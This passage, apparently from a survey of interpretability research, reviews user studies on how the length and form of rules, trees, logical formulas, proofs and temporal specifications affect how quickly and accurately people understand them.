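| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 s (not significant) | +0.9 s (not significant) |

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported the same broad pattern in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier version of the work that tested only verification. Lines and chunks slowed people down much more than repetition did.

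The text and tables of the 2019 paper conflict about where the number of lines had a significant effect. According to the text, the effect was significant only in the recipe domain, but the table gives a p-value of about 0.00001 for the clinical domain and 0.003 for the recipe domain. Lage and colleagues corrected for all their tests together, and the tables contain 66, so the significance threshold should be near 0.0008, and only the clinical p-value is below that. The text and tables conflict in the same way at three other points, which suggests that one of them has the domains swapped throughout. The discrepancy matters little because the estimates for the two domains are so close.

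The gap between one second for a line and six for a chunk is harder to interpret, because readers could scan past lines that did not apply, while Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that nobody could skip a chunk. I would not conclude from the gap that a designer should accept five extra lines to remove one chunk.

No change to the explanation significantly affected accuracy, not even lengthening it from two lines to ten. The instructions probably account for much of this, since people told to put accuracy first can take longer over harder questions. In pilot studies, time pressure greatly reduced accuracy. The practice questions also screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes, so the result applies to readers who could already do the task reasonably well.

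Accuracy was also near its ceiling in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026). Participants read four forms each of a loan rule and a fraud rule, and said how a given condition affected the prediction. For every form, 92% to 100% of answers were correct. Participants rated the three simplified forms as easier than the fourth, but accuracy this high cannot show whether simplifying a rule improves understanding.

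The kind of question mattered at least as much as size. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, about the same delay as adding 9 to 21 lines, and they got more of the counterfactual questions wrong. A refused applicant asks a counterfactual question when she asks whether two years in her job would have changed the decision.

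### Tables, lists and layout

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues asked people to solve problems using credit-scoring models. Unlike Lage and colleagues, they found that people answered less accurately with larger models. People were also more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules.

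A decision table gives each feature its own column (or row) and lists the combinations of values that lead to each outcome. For the lender, it could have six rows, one for each leaf of the tree:

| p | q | r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | any | grant |
| yes | no | yes | grant |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | grant |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | any | refuse |

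This table states 16 conditions, whereas the tree has five tests, because each test in the tree applies to all the branches below it. If tables are easier to use, a count of conditions can rank the harder format as simpler.

Part of the advantage may come from the layout. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, varied the appearance of rules while keeping their content fixed. People answered much faster when conditions on the same feature lined up in a column than when each rule was laid out as ordinary text. Showing the permitted values as small graphics instead of symbols also saved time, but less. Neither change reduced accuracy. Measures of formula size cannot reflect these gains, because the formula stays the same.

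Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec built several notions of size into a learning method in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016). Their program starts with N candidate rules, the longest of which has L conditions, and picks a subset that scores well on a weighted sum. Two of the terms reward small size:

λ₁ × (N − number of rules) + λ₂ × (L × N − total number of conditions)

The other terms reward rule sets that have little overlap between rules, cover every class, and classify the data accurately. Adding a rule with k conditions lowers the score by λ₁ + kλ₂, so the rule has to raise the other terms by at least that much. The weights determine whether a few long rules score higher than many short ones, but the formula doesn't show which of these a reader would prefer.

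The experiment by Lage and colleagues gives no reason to stop penalising overlap between rules. They found that repeating variables had little effect on their readers, and they suggest that researchers have put too much effort into avoiding overlap, but this treats overlap and repetition as the same thing. The rules "if p, grant" and "if q, grant" share no variable, yet both apply to an applicant with p and q. The rules "if p and q, grant" and "if not p and r, grant" both mention p but can never apply together. Two rules can exclude each other only if they share a variable, so removing overlap tends to add repetition.

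Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested their rule sets on people, comparing them with rule lists learned by another program. Readers of the rule sets answered multiple-choice questions about the models faster and more accurately. When asked to describe a class in words, they were about three times as accurate, wrote less and finished sooner. "Else" makes a rule list harder to describe. In the lender's list, for example, a reader who wants to say who gets a loan under "else if r, grant" must work out that the rule applies only to people for whom exactly one of p and q is true.

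This result favours rule sets, which are often longer than rule lists. Yu and colleagues' comparisons showed that a list can be much shorter than a set that fits the same data, although the list's explanation of a single case is longer. The readers' results fit the length per case better than the total length. However, the sets and lists came from different learning programs, so they may have differed in more than whether "else" joined their rules.

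*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) shortened rules by allowing several values in one condition. "Married or divorced, and living in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon" is one rule with two conditions. With one value per condition, the same content takes eight rules and 16 conditions. The multi-value rule doesn't repeat each combination, so a reader has six values to check instead of 16 conditions. In a usability study, people answered more accurately and quickly with this kind of model than with other rule-based models. But this study, too, compared whole models rather than testing one change at a time.

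### How much of a tree a question needs

In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues asked which properties of a tree make it hard to use. Their survey had 98 questions and 69 respondents, and its trees varied in number of leaves, depth and number of branches at each test. The best predictor of difficulty was the depth of the deepest leaf that a person had to reach to answer the question, which depends on the question as well as the tree. They therefore proposed measures that weight the depths of the leaves instead of just counting leaves.

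When people can answer a question by following one path through a decision tree, removing branches that are not on that path makes the tree smaller but doesn't make the question much easier. A question about the whole tree, such as whether any applicant without p can get a loan, may require them to follow many paths.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, sought a measure that would also work across different kinds of model. They counted the elementary operations a computer performs when running a model on one input. Participants worked through three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability), and a small neural network. They then said what each model would output if one input value changed slightly. Slack and colleagues analysed responses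 from the 930 of 1,000 recruits who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two columns, and the neural network's 54% was not significantly better. Some people needed more than half an hour to run the network.

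Time increased with the number of operations. According to the abstract, accuracy also decreased, but the results show a clear decrease only for decision trees. The regressions and networks each covered a narrow range of operation counts, and the two ranges did not overlap, so any effect of the count is hard to separate from the effect of model type. People must also multiply and add decimals to use these models, while a tree requires only comparisons. This difference may explain some of the tree's advantage at any size.

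For trees, the operation count is another measure of path length. In Slack and colleagues' example, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32, or three per test plus two. Their result therefore agrees with Piltaver and colleagues' finding that the part of the tree people have to go through is what slows them down and causes errors.

### Whether small models help people catch errors

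*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people can predict a model's output and tell when to trust it. The 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which adds up weighted features. In the first three experiments, some participants had a model with two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

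As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They may even have memorised the model, since in a pilot for the third experiment their first guesses, made before they saw its prediction, were closer to that prediction. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights of the longer model were the least accurate at predicting its output, worse even than people who used the same model with its weights hidden.

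Better simulation of the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price. People given the short, visible model followed its prices no more closely than people given the long, hidden one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people caught the model's errors by showing them apartments with unusual layouts. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not. The number of features had no strong effect, and the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so showing people a model's weights can make them worse at correcting its errors even when the model is very short.

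Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Two of their results fit this explanation. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it also disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Estimating first may also have given people a different number to start from, so the third experiment alone does not establish the cause.

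These were numerical models, and people might treat if-then rules differently. The comparison of two features with eight is also complicated because everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two-feature model may have looked crude for ignoring six of them, although it was just as accurate.

### When a new name helps

Lage and colleagues expected named chunks to save time, but they added 8 to 13 seconds. Each definition takes up a line, and each line adds about one second, so the average of three named chunks accounts for only about 3 of those seconds. The rest may come from finding the definition and returning to the rule with the result.

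The names also had little benefit. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, "windy" stands for "checking the news or coughing", which nobody could guess and which conflicts with the word's ordinary meaning. Naming did not shorten the text much either, because each named chunk was used only twice. Writing out a chunk of k conditions twice takes 2k terms, while defining a name and using it twice takes k + 3, so naming shortens the text only if the chunk has more than three conditions.

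Research on inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns logic programs from examples, gives a more favourable picture of new names. Some of these systems invent predicates, which are auxiliary relations that shorten the rest of the program. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested such programs in 2016 on 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the programming language Prolog. The programs defined family relations, but under the uninformative name "p". Without an invented predicate, the definition of a great-grandparent needs eight rules, one for each sequence of mothers and fathers:

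- X is p of Y if X is the father of U, U is the father of Z, and Z is the father of Y.
- X is p of Y if X is the father of U, U is the father of Z, and Z is the mother of Y.
- Six more rules cover the other sequences.

With an invented predicate "p1", which means "parent", three rules are enough. Schmid and colleagues measure a program's size by its occurrences of relations and variables, and on this count the definition shrinks from 96 to 24. For "grandfather", the extra predicate makes the program longer, 21 instead of 18. (As printed, that longer program actually defines a parent of someone's father, so the pair is not a clean comparison.)

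The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether the predicate p holds between two people in a family tree. The more the invented predicate shortened a program, the better they understood it. Students who recognised a relation and could give its usual name also scored higher. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, about a third made notes on the question sheets, and some wrote in familiar names before answering any questions.

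The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. Everyone already knows what a parent is, even when the program calls it "p1", whereas Lage and colleagues' readers had to accept arbitrary definitions. The great-grandparent program became four times shorter. The students also used each program for seven questions, which spread out the effort of working out what "p1" meant, while every question in the alien experiments came with a new rule set. Schmid and colleagues mainly measured the number of correct answers, whereas Lage and colleagues found their effect in response time. A name therefore seems most useful when it stands for something familiar, replaces a lot of text, and will be used again. None of these experiments varied these conditions separately.

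Explanations from a learned program can also leave people worse off than no explanation. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, 2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players claimed territories on three islands and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. One group practised on example positions and saw the right moves. Another group also saw explanations from a learned program. For example, the program's advice for winning in two moves is to make a move that creates two pairs for the player and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.

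Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns the number of programs that a learner would have to consider. If there are m templates for rules, p relations to put in them, and at most j conditions per rule, the number of possible programs with n rules is

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

In the game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Two rules allow 1,024 programs, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. With the vocabulary fixed, this limit amounts to a limit on the number of rules.

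The other limit is on the work of applying the program. Ai and colleagues add up the sizes of all the expressions someone would go through to reach an answer. A board counts as 10, and working out a single move on it counts as 34. They predict no benefit unless this total is lower than the total for solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. A longer program can therefore pass this test when a short one fails, if it contains a shortcut, such as counting pairs, that saves the reader a long search.

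The main results came from 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. Explanations made no detectable difference for wins in one move, where the program saved no work. They helped with wins in two moves. For wins in three moves, which took seven rules, people did worse after reading the explanations.

This pattern matches the proposal, but the evidence is weak. Ai and colleagues used written answers from the same experiments to estimate that the online participants could handle two rules and a group of students could handle four. The window was therefore partly fitted to the results it explains. The three strategies differ in difficulty as well as length. Only two students learned without explanations and seven with them, and no effect was detectable. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well.

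*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later study in this line of work, examined explanations written by large language models. It found that they were not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, which is a method for choosing which examples to ask about next.

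## Experiments in which people read logical formulas

Most experiments on rule sets and trees compare models that differ in meaning or layout as well as size. To find out which version of a formula people read best, experimenters have to show them several equivalent versions and compare the results.

### One policy in several standard forms

Knowledge compilation translates a formula into an equivalent form that lets a computer answer questions about it quickly. In 2002 Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis published a "map" of such forms, which compares how compact they are and which questions they make easy to answer. They argued that some forms suit human readers and others only suit machines, but did not define the difference. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019), Booth, Muise and Shah looked for that difference experimentally.

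The lender's two-of-three policy shows how the forms differ:

| Form | What it requires | The lender's policy | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF | an "or" of "and"s | (p and q) or (p and r) or (q and r) | 11 |
| CNF | an "and" of "or"s | (p or q) and (p or r) and (q or r) | 11 |
| Orthogonal DNF | a DNF in which no two conjunctions can hold together | (p and q) or (p and not q and r) or (not p and q and r) | 17 |
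| d-DNNF | parts of an "or" never hold together, and parts of an "and" share no variables | (p and (q or (not q and r))) or (not p and q and r) | 15 |
| MODS | a DNF that lists every successful combination in full | four conjunctions of three literals | 26 |

The d-DNNF formula in the table is also an ordered binary decision diagram, which tests one variable at a time in a fixed order, much like a decision tree. Booth and colleagues added "inverted" versions of three forms, in which a single "not" covers a group. For an applicant who has p but neither q nor r, the inverted description is "p and not (q or r)" instead of "p and not q and not r".

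The formulas described when a simulated agent would take some action. One agent drove on a highway, one sorted casualties in an emergency, and one played chopsticks, a hand game that involves adding up fingers. Participants read a formula as an indented list, with phrases like "all of" and "none of" for the connectives, and decided whether it was true in a given situation. Some agents were designed to behave badly, such as a car that merged left when another vehicle was there, so participants had to read the formula rather than rely on common sense. Twenty-five people at MIT answered 60 questions each.

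Booth and colleagues had planned to test MODS and a similarly long variant of d-DNNF, but people in the pilot studies refused to work through them. So formulas can be long enough to make people give up, and the main experiment covers only lengths that people would tolerate.

Within that range, formula size clearly affected how long people took and how confident they felt, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. The domain affected all three. Whether a formula was in DNF or CNF had no detectable effect on time, confidence or accuracy, although many researchers build DNF explanations because they assume people find them easy to read. The statistical model included size as a separate factor, so this result compares forms at equal size, and a form that makes formulas longer can still slow people down.

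Three other properties each affected one measure:

- People took longer over formulas built from one-variable tests (p = 0.025).
- They were more confident when the parts of each "and" shared no variables (p = 0.040).
- Accuracy depended on whether a "not" covered a whole group (p = 0.046).

None of these is strong evidence. With 24 tests in the main table, about one false positive is likely at the usual 5% threshold, and none of the three would survive a correction for the number of tests. The effect of size on time would survive easily. (Its effect on confidence is less certain. The table lists eight degrees of freedom for size, but its p-values fit a test with one, and with eight the effect on confidence would be borderline too.)

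The lack of an effect on accuracy is also weak evidence, because people got 92.6% of the 1,500 answers right. With only about 110 wrong answers, any increase in errors caused by formula size would be hard to detect.

In interviews after the experiment, Booth and colleagues asked which connectives were hard. Of the 25 participants, 23 named "none of" and only one named "not both of". One participant, shown a formula with two negated groups, said "Yikes, I hate negatives!" The difficulty of "none of" surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be easy because English has a word for it, "nor".

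"Not (q or r)" has four symbols, one fewer than "not q and not r". Merging k negations in this way always saves k − 1 symbols, so a search for the smallest formula will favour the construction that nearly all of these readers singled out as hard.

### A counting operator

Booth and colleagues' forms all use "and", "or" and "not". Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri (2022), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators*, compared DNF with a richer language that has a "tooth" operator. This operator gives each condition a weight, adds up the weights of the conditions that hold, and is true if the total reaches a threshold. In this language, the lender's policy gives p, q and r a weight of 1 each and sets the threshold at 2. If p had a weight of 2 and the threshold were 3, the policy would become "p and at least one of q and r".

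People classified cases using either tooth expressions or one of several types of DNF. They were generally faster with tooth expressions, and those less familiar with logic also found them easier to understand. The type of task, the type of DNF and the reader's background all affected the results.

The task might matter because the amount of work the tooth operator saves depends on the applicant. For an applicant who has only p, a reader of the lender's DNF must find that all three conjunctions fail, while a reader of the tooth expression gets a total of 1 and compares it with 2. For an applicant with p and q, the DNF reader can stop at the first conjunction, so the operator saves less work.

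Their shorter length may not be why people read tooth expressions faster. Adding and comparing is a different procedure from checking conjunctions, and it might be faster even if the expressions were equally long. Their length also depends on whether numbers are counted. Without numbers, the lender's tooth expression has four symbols, the same as AtLeast2(p, q, r). With its three weights and threshold, it has eight, only one fewer than the factored formula.

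### Minimised formulas in English

Most people given a logical explanation will read it in words. Calò, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Is Shortest Always Best?*, asked whether minimising a formula before translating it into English produces a better sentence. They took 1,092 formulas from a collection of students' translations between English and logic, and used an exact search to find all the shortest equivalents of each. The search shortened 680 of them, and the average size fell from 7.12 symbols to 5.52.

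The shortest equivalents of a formula can read very differently from one another. One ten-symbol formula in the collection is about two objects, a and c, and has many equivalents with seven symbols. One amounts to "if a and c are both tetrahedra, then a or c is large". Another amounts to "a is large, or if a and c are both tetrahedra, then c is large". Most readers would probably prefer the first, but both formulas are the same size. Calò and colleagues left the choice to other criteria, such as the probability a language model assigned to each sentence.

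The experiment used three programs to translate the formulas into English. The first translates almost word for word, and the second, by Aarne Ranta, also tidies up the grammar. The third, LoLa, extends Ranta's program by simplifying the formula with standard laws of equivalence, but it doesn't guarantee the shortest result. Forty-two native English speakers rated sentences from each program, with and without minimisation, on a seven-point scale.

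Minimising the formulas generally helped. Ranta's program with minimised formulas had the highest average comprehensibility rating, 5.19. But LoLa's ratings with the original formulas were not significantly lower than any program's ratings with minimised ones. A few routine simplifications therefore seem to provide most of the benefit, and the extra work of proving that no shorter formula exists did not noticeably raise the ratings.

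The largest improvements came from removing redundancy. One original formula produced a sentence saying that it is not the case that if c is behind a then c is not in front of e, and that c is in front of e. Minimising the formula gave "c is in front of e and in back of a", which was rated 2.71 points higher. The new formula is shorter, but it also lacks the original's repeated condition, two negations and "if", so length may account for only part of the gain.

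Raters who gave a sentence a low score also chose a reason. They chose ambiguity 330 times, complexity 306 times and length only 110 times (although the figures for length in the breakdown by program add up to 100). For the word-for-word program, minimising reduced complaints about ambiguity from 119 to 39, about complexity from 110 to 38, and about length from 46 to 14, a fall of about two-thirds in each case. Length may be a bigger problem than these counts suggest, because raters may not know what made a sentence hard. A long sentence gives a reader more ways to group its parts, so some of the harm from length was probably recorded as ambiguity.

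Calò and colleagues also describe how a shorter formula could produce a worse sentence. The Sheffer stroke, written p | q, means "not both p and q". It expresses "not p or not q" with three symbols instead of five. English has no convenient word for it, so a direct translation is "It is not the case that p and q", which they suggest may be harder to understand than "Not p or not q". They did not test this, since their experiment did not include the operator. Much of the trouble with the longer sentence is that, unlike the formula, it is ambiguous, and a reader could take it to mean "p is false, and q is true".

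These ratings measure how comprehensible people think a sentence is. Nobody had to apply the sentences, and agreement between raters was low.

### Short and detailed proofs

Description logics are a family of logics for writing formal vocabularies called ontologies. Researchers in this field face a similar choice of length when they explain why a conclusion follows. The shortest explanation is a justification, a set of statements that implies the conclusion only if none of them is removed. It resembles a sufficient reason, but consists of statements instead of feature values. A proof also includes the steps from those statements to the conclusion.

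Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a faulty medical ontology that implies there are no cell cultures. The justification has five statements:

- Every cell culture contains a cell and contains only cells.
- Every cell culture is a material object.
- Every material object contains an atom.
- Every cell is a compound.
- Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

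Each of the five statements may look reasonable, and a reader can study them all without seeing the problem. A proof shows that every cell culture must contain an atom, that this atom must be a cell, and that it would therefore be a compound, which is impossible. The proof is a longer explanation, but it lets the reader see where the ontology is wrong.

In the experiment, Borgwardt and colleagues compared detailed proofs with shorter ones that merged or omitted easy steps, showing both as text and as tree diagrams. They did not test justifications on their own, because they had chosen examples that they thought needed more explanation. Sixteen students with some knowledge of logic each worked through four proofs and rated the short ones as easier. When the students ranked the four kinds at the end, the long text came last, significantly below both short versions. The long diagram had a median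 rank of 2, close to the short diagram's 1.5. The long text repeated each conclusion every time a later step used it, so the students may have objected to the repetition more than to the number of steps.

This study did not objectively test how well people understood the proofs. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) reports later studies that did, but those compared diagrams with text and did not vary length. In one, 173 people tended to rank diagrams above text but did not answer more questions correctly with them. The average score was only 2.36 out of 12, so the questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people understand short proofs better just because they rate them as easier.

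In the latest round, published in July 2026 as *In the Heart of the Beholder*, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues tested whether people who already know a subject need to see less of a proof. Participants read one proof after watching a video that covered about half of its steps, and another without preparation. Both proofs were about invented subjects (magical artefacts and science fiction). The proofs started collapsed, and participants clicked to reveal the steps they wanted.

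Among the 95 people in the analysis, the video made no significant difference to the number of clicks, the time taken or the perceived difficulty. This does not mean that everyone needs the full proof. In interviews with seven further participants, all with some knowledge of logic, some said they opened every step because they doubted what they had learned from the video. The instructions also conflicted, since people had to complete a test on the proof but were supposed to open a step only when necessary. Some could pass the test from its wording alone.

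In 2022 Alrabbaa and colleagues listed comparing bare justifications with full proofs as future work, and the 2026 round did not include this comparison. The series therefore supports leaving out easy steps, at least to please readers, but does not show that the shortest explanation is the best.

### Expressions of the same size

Programmers read logical formulas every day in the conditions that decide which part of a program runs. *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms* (Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, 2019) tested 220 programmers and found that only some negations make conditions harder to read. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* (Baron, Granot and colleagues, 2024) examined this more closely with 205 professional developers. Each developer read short pieces of code that set some variables to true or false and then tested a condition, and said what the code would print.

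In the first part, every condition had three literals, joined either all by "and" or all by "or". Zero to three of the literals were negative. The developers almost always answered correctly, so the results concern how long they took. One negation slowed them down, and a second slowed them further, but a third made no significant difference. Baron and colleagues suggest that three negations make a regular pattern, which is easier to read than a mixture. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data, but developers were also faster on average with zero or three negations than with one or two.

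Counting literals gives all these conditions the same size, although people took different amounts of time on them. Counting symbols gives them sizes from 5 to 8, which fits the times better but wrongly predicts that the third negation will add as much time as the first.

The second part compared equivalent conditions. "Not not p or not not q" has seven symbols and "not (not p and not q)" has six, and both mean "p or q". The developers were significantly faster with the seven-symbol version, perhaps because it is easy to see that each "not not" cancels out. So a longer formula can be easier to read than a shorter equivalent, though a method that minimises size would produce neither formula.

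In a larger follow-up, *Tracing vs. comprehension* (Baron and Feitelson, 2026) tested all 16 conditions that join two variables with "and" or "or" and have at most one "not" in front of each variable and at most one in front of the whole condition. The 362 participants did two tasks. In the tracing task, they saw a coloured shape and said what the code would print. In the other, which Baron and Feitelson call comprehension, they marked every region of a diagram where the condition was true, so they had to work out its meaning for all inputs.

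Size predicted tracing time very well. All 16 conditions have two variables and one connective, so they differ in size only through the number of negations. Each negation added about 2.6 seconds, and a negation in front of the whole condition added about 2 seconds more.

Working out the full meaning was harder and depended less neatly on size. The 16 conditions form eight equivalent pairs, and Baron (2025) gives the share of correct answers for each in his thesis, *Not Easy To Understand*:

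| Shorter version | Symbols | Correct | Longer version | Symbols | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 3 | 95% | not (not p or not q) | 6 | 52% |
| p or q | 3 | 81% | not (not p and not q) | 6 | 59% |
| p and not q | 4 | 92% | not (not p or q) | 5 | 60% |
| not p and q | 4 | 89% | not (p or not q) | 5 | 68% |
| not (p and q) | 4 | 68% | not p or not q | 5 | 55% |
| not (p or q) | 4 | 85% | not p and not q | 5 | 95% |
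| p or not q | 4 | 56% | not (not p and q) | 5 | 51% |
| not p or q | 4 | 52% | not (p and not q) | 5 | 61% |

In a test that combined time and correctness, the shorter version did significantly better in the first five pairs. The last three pairs showed no significant difference after correction for the number of tests, so the longer version was never significantly better. This is probably the best evidence for choosing the smaller of two equivalent formulas. But every extra symbol in these pairs is a "not", so the experiment doesn't show whether an extra "and" or an extra variable would have the same effect.

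The fifth pair also compares two ways of writing the Sheffer stroke. Programmers understood "not (p and q)" better than "not p or not q", the reverse of what Calò and colleagues expected for English. Code has brackets, which remove the ambiguity of "it is not the case that p and q". A short formula may therefore be easy to read as a formula but hard to read in words.

Size explains much less when formulas differ in meaning. Six of the conditions have four symbols, yet the share of correct answers ranges from 52% for "not p or q" to 92% for "p and not q". Baron and Feitelson attribute much of the difficulty to "or", especially when combined with "not". On average, people got 76% right for conditions written with "and" and 63% for those with "or".

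The gap is even wider when the table is grouped by meaning. The eight conditions that are true in only one of the four possible cases average about 80%, and the eight that are true in three cases average about 60%. This resembles Feldman's finding that people learn a concept more easily from the smaller group of examples. The gap may also arise simply because people had to mark three regions instead of one, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. Either way, the difficulty comes from the formula's meaning, so rewriting the formula cannot remove it.

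Of these experiments, only Booth and colleagues' measured the effect of size while accounting for form and negated groups. Size affected time and perhaps confidence. Together with the ratings and the paired conditions, this supports removing repeated conditions and negations that cancel out. The case for minimising further is weaker. Once the redundancy is gone, removing the last symbol often means moving a "not" outside a bracket. This helped programmers with "not (p and q)", made no reliable difference with "not (p or q)", and produced the "none of" that Booth and colleagues' readers disliked.

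## Experiments with temporal logic, regular expressions and automata

The formulas in those experiments describe one situation at a time. Temporal formulas can describe sequences of situations in very few symbols. Suppose a program explains a delivery robot's behaviour with the three-symbol formula "motor until depot". The formula requires the robot to be at the depot at some step and the motor to be on at every step before that. The motor may keep running afterwards, although many readers would take the formula to mean that it stops. If the robot starts at the depot, the formula is true even if the motor never runs, and if the robot never arrives, the formula is false however long the motor runs.

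Everyday English is a poor guide to the meaning of "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination with one that won't leave the dock until its battery is full. Most people would expect the first robot's motor to stop on arrival, but few would expect the second robot to leave the moment its battery is full.

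A temporal operator is compact because it applies to every step of a run. Without it, a formula needs separate variables for each step, as in "depot at step 1, or motor at step 1 and (depot at step 2, or motor at step 2 and (...))". This takes 117 symbols for a run of 30 steps and 237 for 60 steps. Operator order also matters. If a lamp flashes forever, "always eventually on" is true and "eventually always on" is false, although both have three symbols. If the run ends, both formulas mean that the lamp is on at the last step.

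### The same rule in different formalisms

The length a formula needs can also depend on whether runs end. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a philosopher who, if she wants to eat her ice cream, must do so before it melts. If each run ends when the ice cream melts, the five-symbol formula "always (wants implies eventually eats)" is enough. In standard linear temporal logic (LTL), where runs go on forever, the formula must also state that the ice cream eventually melts and then stays melted, and the paper's version has 22 symbols.

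The gaps can be far larger between formulas and automata. Suppose a lender stores each payment history as a string of letters, "p" for a month paid and "m" for a month missed. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that programmers use to search text. In a regex, a dot matches any character, a star allows any number of repetitions, and {9} means exactly nine. The table compares three rules the lender might use to flag applicants, with temporal formulas for runs that end:

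| Flag the applicant if | Regex | Temporal formula | Smallest deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tenth payment was missed | `.{9}m.*` (7 characters) | 10 symbols | 12 states |
| the tenth payment from the end was missed | `.*m.{9}` (7 characters) | 15 symbols | 1,024 states |
| the number of missed payments is even | `(p*mp*m)*p*` (11 characters) | none exists | 2 states |

The second automaton is so large because it reads the history from the beginning and the history could end after any month. Its state therefore has to record the last ten payments. These have 1,024 possible patterns, and each pattern needs its own state, because any month in which two patterns differ will be tenth from the end after enough further payments. If the rule were about the twentieth payment from the end, the regex would be one character longer and the automaton would have over a million states.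 A nondeterministic automaton, in which one symbol can lead to several states at once, needs only 11 states for the original rule, but a reader would have to keep track of all the states it could be in.

The first two rules are equally simple when measured by regex length, but the second is 85 times as complex as the first when measured by number of states. The third rule is the simplest by number of states, although LTL cannot express it. A person would probably find the first two about equally easy to understand in English.

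### Checking whether a specification is safe

Besides auditing the literature, Siu and colleagues tested whether people can use temporal formulas to check an agent's behaviour. Their 62 participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with time windows and numerical comparisons, as in "at some step from 0 to 20, the distance to the flag is below 1".

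Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would score 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, more than the average participant.

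Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were right much more often than wrong when a specification was valid, and the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed. People who knew more about formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred the English text, though the format had no significant effect on accuracy.

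The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and a nesting depth of 2 to 4. Neither measure significantly predicted whether people answered correctly, although errors rose slightly with both. Siu and colleagues think that stronger influences may have masked an effect of size, which seems plausible.

The experiment included no short formulas. The smallest specification had 17 symbols, while the longest of Baron's paired programming conditions had six, so the experiment could not detect a difference between very short and moderately long formulas. The longer specifications also differed in meaning from the shorter ones. An extra constraint adds symbols, but it can also rule out a losing plan and make "valid" the right answer.

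Low scores could also hide an effect of formula size, because someone who guesses or approves everything answers the same way whatever the formula's length. Probably not everyone did this. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 9 percentage points on 30 questions, less than half of what Siu and colleagues found, so some participants must have been much better at the task than others. Testing for the effect among the better readers would be more informative than averaging over everyone.

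The experiment is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter, and better evidence that a specification only a few lines long can be unusable for checking safety.

### Asking readers to show their work

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. A robot now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. One group only read the specifications. The other two had to support each answer with robot routes that satisfied the specification, giving three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". One of these two groups got automatic feedback on whether their routes satisfied the specification.

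| Condition | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
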